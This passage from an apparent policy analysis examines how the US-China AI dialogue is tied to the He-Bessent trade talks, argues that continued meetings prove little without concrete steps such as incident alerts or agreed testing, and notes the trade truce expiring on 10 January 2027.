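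This arrangement helps because He and Bessent meet regularly and have the authority to settle things, which a group of engineers would lack. But it makes it easy for either side to offer a concession on AI in exchange for one on trade, and a breakdown in the trade talks would leave the AI dialogue without a forum. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended nearly the opposite, a dialogue among technical experts who would not negotiate at all.

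The evidence fits a loose link between the dispute and cooperation on AI. The dispute has not stopped the presidents from discussing AI, but concern for the wider relationship has restrained some American measures, and trade officials control the agenda. Nobody has yet shown that technical work can continue whatever happens over chips.

### Why continued talks prove little

An exchange of views is easy to keep going because neither government has to restrain a company, reveal a weakness or accept the other's test results. The talks may have continued despite the chip rule partly because neither side had yet asked the other for a major concession.

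Both governments also have reasons to keep talking besides making AI safer. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concludes that Beijing was using the May summit to gain time and to head off new tariffs and export controls. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials said in July that the AI talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Each side could get what it wanted from years of meetings without any change in how AI models are tested or released.

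Some benefits of talks are hard for outsiders to see. An official who learns how the other side investigates an AI accident may react more calmly to the next one, and a crisis avoided this way would go unreported. That is a reason to continue the talks, but it doesn't show that they have worked. Better evidence would be one government alerting the other to an incident that embarrassed its own developers, or delaying a release because of tests both accepted. By early December, neither government had made any such alert or delay public.

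The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce, which they extended in September, expires on 10 January 2027. If they let it lapse, the AI dialogue would face a harder test than it did in Shenzhen, because it takes place within the trade talks, which would also be in trouble.
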